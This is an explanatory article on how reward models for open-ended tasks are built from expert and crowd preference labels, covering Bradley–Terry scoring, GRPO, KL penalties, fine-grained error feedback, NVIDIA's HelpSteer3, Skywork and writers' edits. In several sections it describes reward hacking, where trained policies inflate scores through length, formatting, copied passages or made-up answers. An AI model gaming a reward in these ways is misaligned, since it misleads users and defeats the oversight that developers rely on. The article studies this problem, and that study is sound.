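# Reward models trained on expert preferences for open-ended tasks

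## How expert preferences become a training signal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers fit it to human judgments so that the responses people prefer tend to score higher. They then use the scores to train the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes many attempts, receives a number for each, and shifts toward whatever earned high numbers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The feedback may come from contractors without specialist training or from people with professional skill in the task, such as clinical psychologists judging replies to a patient. Judgments from skilled people are called expert labels.

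Some tasks need no reward model of this kind because a program can check the result. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes two of them. For certain mathematics problems with one correct answer, the model writes its answer in a box and a rule compares it with the answer key. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. Writing a short story, planning research and replying to a frightened patient are open-ended tasks, meaning that no program can check the result and its quality is a matter of judgment.

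Experts could instead write good answers for the policy to imitate, and most projects do start that way, with a stage called supervised fine-tuning. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of one synonym over another. Lambert also observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

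Reinforcement learning produces more responses than any panel of experts could judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for 200 steps to write counselling replies, with 512 rollouts (responses or whole conversations generated during training) at each step. A psychologist who spent two minutes on each of the 102,400 replies would need about 3,400 hours, and would have to judge them throughout the run because every update changes the policy that writes the next batch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for this reason. They instead collected judgments on less than 1% of the system's interactions and used a learned reward for the rest. The reward model therefore substitutes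 for the experts' oversight, and experts see almost none of what the policy writes in training.

### Collecting the comparisons

The developers have a model write two or more responses to each prompt in a set. An expert reads the responses and marks the one they prefer. Two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred, form a preference pair.

Lambert recommends collecting preferences on responses from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model family has its own patterns of phrasing and the reward model will later have to score them. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the people who wrote the original posts.

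Experts are asked to compare responses rather than score them because two psychologists may disagree about what deserves a seven out of ten and still agree about which of two replies is better. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more easily than scores in some domains, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning preferences. Rankings speed up the work further. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but those pairs are not independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together.

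A comparison identifies the better of two responses, but both may be poor. Labellers often record how strongly they prefer a response, but most training procedures use only which one they preferred. Labellers also disagree with each other. Inter-rater agreement, meaning how often two raters give the same verdict on the same item, was about 73% among the contractors who labelled for InstructGPT, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI had selected these roughly 40 people with a screening test, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the prompts. Expertise does not obviously raise agreement. Researchers on the summarization project also agreed with each other 73% of the time when they compared summaries.

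Cost limits the number of labels. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Lambert also warns that buyers must book labellers weeks ahead for fields in high demand, such as mathematics or programming.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning pairs into scores takes a rule that connects the two. Most reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt *x* and two responses *A* and *B* with scores *r*, the probability that a labeller prefers *A* is

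$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%. A score difference of 1 gives 73% for the higher-scoring response, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

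To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. For every preference pair they compute the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where *y*⁺ is the preferred response and *y*⁻ the rejected one. They then adjust the model to make the average loss smaller. Suppose the preferred reply already scores 1 point higher. The loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The size of the correction equals the probability that the model had given to the wrong choice, 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so the pairs in the wrong order pull hardest. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on some of their labellers picked those labellers' preferred response 72% of the time, close to the rate at which two labellers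 agreed. For labellers whose judgments had not gone into the training the figure was 70%.

A large difference in score means that labellers will choose the same response almost every time, but that response may be only slightly better. The scores will be far apart if every psychologist notices a trivial slip in one reply, but they may hardly differ if half of the psychologists overlook dangerous advice. The formula also lets the predicted rate of disagreement approach zero as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people make some mistakes even in clear cases, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Testing the model's calibration, such as whether its 73% predictions come true 73% of the time, requires fresh labels.

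Comparisons also leave the absolute level of the scores open. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choice as scores of 102 and 101. What is more, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

and note that *r* and *r′* fit the preference data equally well, whatever value *C* takes for each prompt. If a reply to a grieving patient scores 3 and a reply to a patient with insomnia scores 1, the comparisons give no ground for calling the first reply better. Developers often shift all scores so that some reference set averages zero. That settles one constant for the whole model and leaves the separate constants for each prompt as free as before. The gap comes from the way people collect the data, since nothing in the Bradley–Terry model requires both responses to answer the same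 prompt, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. Labellers could compare replies across prompts, but the usual procedure never asks them to.

### Training the policy on the scores

Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning can begin without further input from the experts. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses and the reward model scores them. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Here is one group of four replies to the same patient, with invented scores.

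| Reply | Score | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.18 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.39 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.57 |

The mean score is 0.5. The update makes A and B more probable, makes D less probable, and does not push C either way. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the advantages, so the unknown constant for each prompt does no harm here. One reason *DeepSeekMath* gives for the design is that GRPO uses the reward model's scores only to compare responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned from the same kind of comparison. The method needs many samples. DeepSeek drew 64 responses per question in that work, and Baldo and colleagues drew 16.

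Every word of a reply gets the same advantage. If reply A contains four sensible sentences and one careless one, the update reinforces all five. Only averaging over many groups can separate the sensible sentences from the careless one.

The last column follows the original version of GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Baldo and colleagues leave out this division. With it, the last column would stay the same even if every difference in the table were a hundred times smaller, so gaps of a hundredth of a point would affect the policy as much as gaps of a whole point. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists this among the method's biases. If the reward model has learned from labellers who disagree a quarter of the time, such small gaps may well be noise.

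Much of the earlier work used PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO also needs an advantage, but it gets its baseline from another network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline instead, which saves the memory the value model would need. It keeps PPO's other main device, clipping. Once an update has moved a word's probability outside a narrow band around its old value, moving it further in that direction brings no extra gain.

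Clipping limits each single step. A KL penalty limits the total distance. KL divergence is a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the model it started as, and Stiennon and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply twenty times as probable, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.3 points from the reply's reward. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

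β controls how far training can move the policy from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution. If training reached its optimum, the probability of every response would equal its starting probability times *e* raised to the power *r*/β, rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1 point. With β at 1, the better reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, which is a 73% share and exactly the rate at which labellers prefer it. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy almost always chooses a reply that experts only mildly prefer.

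A KL penalty does not correct the reward model, however. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that it restrains good changes to the policy as well as bad ones, since it depends only on the policy's distance from the reference model. GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss instead of the reward, and developers may set its coefficient very low. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement.

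Training optimizes a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward. The gold reward is the judgment the score is meant to represent, such as the verdict a psychologist would give after reading the reply. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through features that do not make the response better. Over-optimization means training past the point where raising the proxy reward stops raising the gold reward. Researchers have tried to predict that point with scaling laws.

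### Scalar models, generative models and judges

The reward model described so far is scalar, meaning that it takes in text and outputs a number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as "discriminative". Running it on every rollout takes little compute, but it gives no reasons for its scores, so a psychologist who distrusts a score has no reasoning to dispute.

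A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its score or verdict. Developers can train it on the same expert preferences, and a reader can check the assessment for mistakes, though the text may not be what caused the score. DeepSeek did something similar for questions without a definite answer, such as creative writing. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company's preference data included the reasoning that led to each reward, which lowered the risk of reward hacking in some tasks.

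An LLM judge is a general language model that developers prompt to grade responses, with no special training for the job. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* reprints a widely used instruction for the judge to compare two answers, give a short explanation, ignore the answers' length and order, and finish with A, B or a tie. The judge may also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria.

The three differ in how they incorporate an expert's judgment. Scalar and generative reward models learn it from labels on particular responses, which the expert need not be able to explain. A judge has only its general training and its prompt. The categories mix in practice, so it is worth checking who made the labels. A reward model can have the same form as a model of expert preferences even when a machine supplied every label. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3,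 judge each pair of responses four times in random order, kept the pairs with a clear winner, and trained a scalar reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It is simpler and avoids the reinforcement learning loop, but in its basic form it learns only from the responses already in the dataset.

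### From simulated robots to verifiable rewards

The modern form of the method grew out of work on games and robotics. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had a good formula for. The researchers deliberately used non-experts, who needed no special knowledge to recognise a backflip.

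Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times that size, trained only by imitation, were preferred 43% of the time. For their larger model, about a third of the lead over imitation came from writing longer summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same steps to the full range of requests customers sent to OpenAI. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The training target depends on who the labellers are, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their result reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general.

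From 2024, researchers turned to tasks with answers that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. DeepSeek then trained its R1-Zero model on rewards from fixed rules for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, more than five million outputs in all. It did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found that they were open to reward hacking in large runs and took a lot of compute to retrain. It did use them to train its main R1 model on general requests, where no rule applied, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

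By 2026, Baldo and colleagues were describing verifiable rewards as the standard. They still defend preference models for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, arguing that a preference can capture information that is hard to write down. For example, a psychologist may recognise a good reply without being able to list everything that makes it good.

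## Labels on single sentences and labels from specialists

A preference label covers a whole response and does not record which sentence led the annotator to prefer it. Developers can ask annotators to mark where an answer goes wrong, or hire annotators who know the subject better. Researchers at the University of Washington and other institutions tried marking errors in 2023, and NVIDIA hired specialists for a dataset it released in 2025.

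### Marking errors inside an answer

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies long-form question answering, in which a model receives a question and some Wikipedia passages and writes an answer of a few sentences. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so a good answer needed background as well as the bare fact. The team first trained a small language model on 1,000 human-written answers, then collected feedback on the model's own answers.

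The annotators were 15 non-expert workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers chose them after reviewing about 70 attempts at a five-question qualification test. The workers didn't need to know the subject because the passages contained the facts. A worker highlighted any text in the policy's answer that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and, in the rest of the answer, any claims that the passages contradicted or did not support. The worker also marked sentences in the passages that held information missing from the answer. Finally, the worker rewrote the answer to fix every error, and edits like these can also serve as preference labels.

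Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant or repetitive for 83% of clauses, on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences, and on whether anything was missing for 85% of answers. About 75% of all answers had something missing, and two people who marked answers incomplete at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, which makes the 85% less impressive. Based on these results, the team chose to score relevance for each clause (splitting sentences at commas and semicolons), factual errors for each sentence, and completeness once per answer.

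They then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input and predicts whether each clause contains an error. The fact model also takes the passages as input and makes the same prediction for each sentence. Both give +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The completeness model gives one number for the whole answer. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers, where the preferred answer was the one that left out less.

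In ordinary RLHF the entire reward arrives at the last token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Wu and colleagues instead placed each reward at the token that ends the clause or sentence it belongs to. The reward at token *t* is

$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here *k* runs over the three reward models and *j* over the segments each one scores. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if segment *j* ends at token *t* and 0 otherwise, and *w* is each model's weight. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied token by token. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

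One of the paper's examples asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. Suppose the policy answers: "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes. Water boils at a lower temperature there, and Denver is popular with skiers." The first sentence is false and the last clause is irrelevant. Suppose also that the reward models catch both errors and find no others, and that the completeness model gives 0.2. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

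| Part of the answer | Relevance × 0.3 | Facts × 0.5 | Completeness × 0.3 | Reward at its last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes. | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.20 |
| Water boils at a lower temperature there, | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| and Denver is popular with skiers. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |

The +0.5 in the last row is for the whole second sentence. The answer's total reward is 0.36, and would have been 1.36 if its first sentence had been true. PPO computes each token's advantage from the rewards at that token and later, so the penalty for the false sentence lowers the advantage of the tokens in that sentence but not of the tokens after it.

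The rewards in the table also have a weakness. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence with a single clause raises the total reward by 0.2, because the sentence earns 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant. The increase is 0.1 if the relevance weight is 0.4, and 0.3 if the weight is 0.2. Wu and colleagues trained policies with all three weights, and the results moved in the expected direction. Lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer, reduced the share of clauses that passed the relevance model from 64% to 43%, and raised the share of sentences that passed the fact model from 76% to 86%.

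Removing a reward model altogether had a larger effect. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became 76% longer. Without the fact model, the policy answered directly and often made the answer up. Each reward model prevented a form of reward hacking that the other two would have rewarded.

### What the marked errors gained

For comparison, the same 15 workers also gave ordinary preference labels, choosing between pairs drawn from four answers to each question. Each job took about six minutes per question. The reward model trained on these preferences picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs, the relevance model on 69.6% of clauses and the fact model on 77.8% of sentences. Wu and colleagues conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous to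 judge than one kind of error, which is plausible when both answers contain several kinds. But the low accuracy also means that the ordinary method had a weak reward model in this comparison, since the ones trained for InstructGPT reached 72%.

Workers then judged the trained policies on 200 test questions. The policy trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevant and repetitive text. For overall quality, workers preferred the policy trained on marked errors on 30.5% of questions and the other policy on 24.5%. This difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance.

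These results mix two changes, since the rewards were both more specific and better placed. A second experiment changed only the placement. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue prompts without toxic language, and took the scores from Perspective, an existing toxicity detector. One version of the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence had caused. If *P* is the toxicity score, the sentence rewards add up to

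$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[P(y_1\ldots y_{j-1})-P(y_1\ldots y_j)\big]=P(\varnothing)-P(y_1\ldots y_n)$$

because all the terms in between cancel. The two totals differ only by a constant, so both versions rewarded the same texts. Yet toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and only to 0.130 with the single reward. The team tuned the KL penalty separately for each version, which could account for some of the gap, but the policy did seem to learn faster when the reward arrived close to the words that had earned it.

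The method needs a list of error types, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that writing one for each new task takes real effort. They also had passages that any careful reader could use to check an answer. Without such passages, annotators need to know the subject themselves.

### Recruiting specialists for 40,000 comparisons

NVIDIA returned to comparing whole responses but changed the annotators. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots and had two of 17 language models respond to each. They divided the 40,476 samples into four subsets, each with its own requirements for who could annotate it.

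| Subset | Samples | Extra requirement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | none | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | fluency in the language | 0.857 |

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The data company Scale AI supplied the annotators for the three English subsets, and the translation company Translated supplied those for the multilingual one. Slightly over half of the samples come from specialists, but their expertise varies widely, from fluency in Korean for comparing two chatbot answers to training in psychology for judging a counselling reply.

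Three to five annotators judged each sample independently. They used a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They could also say that neither response was valid. Each annotator explained their judgment in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet to check claims, but NVIDIA barred them from using language models. For code, they were instructed to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed an accepted style, in addition to the standard criteria.

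The team then dropped any sample that at least one annotator had called invalid. For each remaining sample, it kept the three ratings closest to each other, discarded the sample if those three differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to a whole number. Suppose five software engineers rate a pair of programs +2, +2, +3, −1 and −3. This procedure keeps the first three ratings, which average 2.33, and records a preference of +2 for the second program. Two of the five engineers preferred the first program, but the final label does not reflect their ratings. They may have been careless, but experts can also have real differences of opinion.

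The agreement figures in the table come after this filtering. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. NVIDIA used a weighted version in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings, so confusing +2 with +3 costs little and confusing +3 with −3 costs a lot. A value near 0.9 is very high, but discarding the ratings that disagree most is bound to raise it, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues themselves credit the filtering along with recruitment and quality control. The general annotators also agreed as closely as the STEM graduates and software engineers did, so the figures give no sign that expertise made the labels more consistent.

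### Reward models trained on the specialists' labels

NVIDIA trained scalar reward models on these labels, starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The team used a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". It tested the models on two public benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and varies the length and formatting of both. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. The model trained on the three English subsets picked the right response 79.9% of the time on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. A model trained only on the multilingual subset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 69.4% on JudgeBench. The best results published with the two benchmarks were 70.1% and 64.3%.

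The English model learned to reward length, even though the people hired to label its data had degrees and engineering experience. It picked the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were short, but only 59.8% when the incorrect one was long, and 54.9% when the long response also had headings and bold text. The corresponding figures for the multilingual model were 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7%.

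A reward model trained only on the code labels got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs right, close to guessing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because the engineers were instructed to judge comments and style as well as whether the program works, while JudgeBench counts only whether it works. The labels could therefore reflect good professional practice but predict correctness poorly.

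The team then used the reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The algorithm was similar to GRPO and compared each response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses in its group. For comparison, the team also trained a policy with an older NVIDIA reward model.

| Reward model used in training | Its RM-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
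|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| English | 79.9% | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |

All three reward models improved the policy on MT-Bench, Arena Hard and WildBench, and the English one improved it most. But the reward model with the highest accuracy on RM-Bench produced the smallest gains. One possible reason is that each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data, so most of the prompts in the multilingual run were in languages other than the ones tested. Another is that a language model grades the answers in all three tests. If the graders give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, a reward model with the same bias will look better than it is. Having the specialists compare the new policy's answers with the old one's would help separate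 these explanations.

NVIDIA also trained generative reward models on the same data. The best reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, and averaging the scores from 32 written assessments per response raised the best results to 85.5% and 78.6%. But a single judgment took more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, and NVIDIA considered these models much less practical for reinforcement learning.

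Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, did use generative models for reinforcement learning, at a smaller scale. They trained scalar and generative reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on the HelpSteer3 labels, and only the generative ones learned from the annotators' written reasons. The generative models were clearly better at picking the preferred response from a pair, but most of that advantage disappeared when the team used them to train a policy. A policy that reasoned before answering scored 35.8% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the 8-billion-parameter generative model, and 33.2% when trained with the scalar model of the same size. On WildBench, the policy trained with the generative model scored slightly lower, 48.3 against 49.8.

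*RRC* traces the problem to how developers turn a verdict into a number. The usual method shows the generative model a new response next to a reference response and uses the probability of the word that names the winner as the reward. But once the model has written out its reasoning, the reasoning usually already points to a winner, so that probability moves close to 0 or 1. A slightly better response then gets almost the same reward as a far better one.

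To fix this, the team asked the model only for rankings. In one version, a response's reward is the number of other responses in its group that it beats. The team used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, so four responses with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins have advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In another version, the reward is the number of responses it beats from a fixed set generated by an earlier policy. This version raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 39.4% and the WildBench score to 58.1. With a majority vote over eight judgments for each comparison, the scores rose to 41.3% and 59.8.

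The main results do not include a scalar model whose scores were also converted to ranks, so part of the gain may come from ranking in general. The results also do not show that the annotators' reasons helped. When the generative model gave only a verdict, without reasoning, the AlpacaEval 2 score under the usual method fell only from 35.8% to 35.1%.

### What expertise adds

To find out whether experts label responses differently from non-experts, researchers need both groups to judge the same responses. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs, two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

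In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) used about 10,000 of these pairs to measure which traits each group rewarded. A language model marked which response in each pair showed more of a trait, such as verbosity, and Findeis compared those marks with the annotators' choices. The measure, called strength, is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the responses differed on the trait. It is positive if annotators tended to choose the response with more of the trait and negative if they tended to reject it. Findeis drew two samples of labels from each human group and also measured labels from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo.

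| The response... | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three groups rewarded the same traits, the experts slightly less than the crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo the most. If one response had been wordier in every pair, these strengths would mean that experts chose it about 65% of the time and crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo about 69%. Two samples from the same group never differed by more than 0.02, so the gap on verbosity is probably real, but the gap on bold and italics is too small to tell.

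Findeis suggests that crowdworkers and the AI annotator may rely on simpler rules of thumb, such as choosing the longer answer. But most of the experts' strengths are about 85% of the crowdworkers', whatever the trait, and the same pattern would also appear if experts shared the crowdworkers' tastes but judged less consistently. A preference for longer responses also doesn't prove that length was the reason, since a longer response may contain more useful information. The table does show that a graduate degree doesn't remove the taste for length and formatting. GPT-4-Turbo also graded MT-Bench in NVIDIA's experiment, and its strong showing here makes it more likely that a shared taste helped the English reward model.

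In a rougher comparison, a reward model trained only on NVIDIA's STEM subset scored 78.4% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, while one trained only on the general subset scored 77.1% and 69.7%. The STEM subset, which STEM graduates labeled, worked about as well with roughly a quarter as many samples. The graduates' expertise could explain this, but the STEM prompts also resemble the benchmarks' questions more closely, and no one had non-specialists label the same prompts.

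The strongest case for investing in something other than specialists comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team, at Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled a larger set with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes and labelled those next, which produced about a million pairs over the whole stage. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions without further human help.

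The resulting 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above NVIDIA's scalar models with almost nine times as many parameters. It was also less biased by style. On the RM-Bench pairs where length or formatting favoured the incorrect response, it chose the correct one 86.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for NVIDIA's English model.

The result depended on curation as well as the number of pairs. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. Liu and colleagues also found that filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for filtering by humans.

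The way annotators worked affected how useful their labels were. In another test, the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had notes on what a good response to that prompt should contain, the score reached 72.1. With the full procedure, which required a search engine for factual claims and allowed help from language models, it reached 74.2. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gain of 0.4 may be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be. NVIDIA barred its specialists from using language models, whereas Skywork counts labels made with their help as human if the annotator makes the final decision.

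Better tools can therefore replace some expertise, at least where a search or a test run can settle the question. Most pairs in RM-Bench and JudgeBench are of that kind, because one response is correct and the other is not. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more data kept improving reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. An annotator can use a search engine to check a date, but not to decide which of two stories is better written.

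## Professional writers' edits as preference labels

In ordinary comparisons, an annotator may have to choose between two paragraphs that are equally full of clichés. To avoid this, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers edit weak paragraphs. The edited version should be better than the original, and the two differ only where the writer saw a problem.

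### From an edit to a training label

To build the LAMP dataset (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), the team took paragraphs from outlets such as *The New Yorker* and *The New York Times*, had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing instruction, and gave the instructions to three language models. Eighteen writers who had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree, mostly in fiction or poetry, then edited the responses. For each edit, a writer highlighted a phrase, rewrote or deleted it, and labeled the change with one of seven categories, such as cliché, purple prose or unnecessary exposition. The first release contained 1,057 paragraphs and 8,035 edits. By 2025 the dataset had grown to 1,282 paragraphs.

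After editing a paragraph, each writer scored the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. Some writers were far stricter than others. One writer's median score for unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the team rescaled the scores to give every writer the same mean and spread.

The writers graded their own work, so the second score was not fully independent. As a check, 12 of them ranked three versions of paragraphs they had never seen: the original, another writer's edit and a language model's edit. They ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.505 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This suggests that the edited version is usually better, but the training labels always mark it as better.

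Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,000 of the LAMP paragraphs to train what they call Writing Quality Reward Models, or WQRM. One paragraph describes someone waiting in a parked car during a rainstorm. Among other changes, the editor cut a clause that compared the rhythm of the rain to the narrator's heartbeat. The rescaled score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. This single edited paragraph gives four training items:

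| What the model reads | What it should output |
|---|---|
| Original, then edited version | The second is better |
| Edited version, then original | The first is better |
| Original alone | 3.3 |
| Edited version alone | 7.0 |

Showing each pair in both orders keeps the model from learning that the better paragraph comes second. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, but the scalar items do, so a 7 for a paragraph about a rainstorm should mean the same as a 7 for a travel article.

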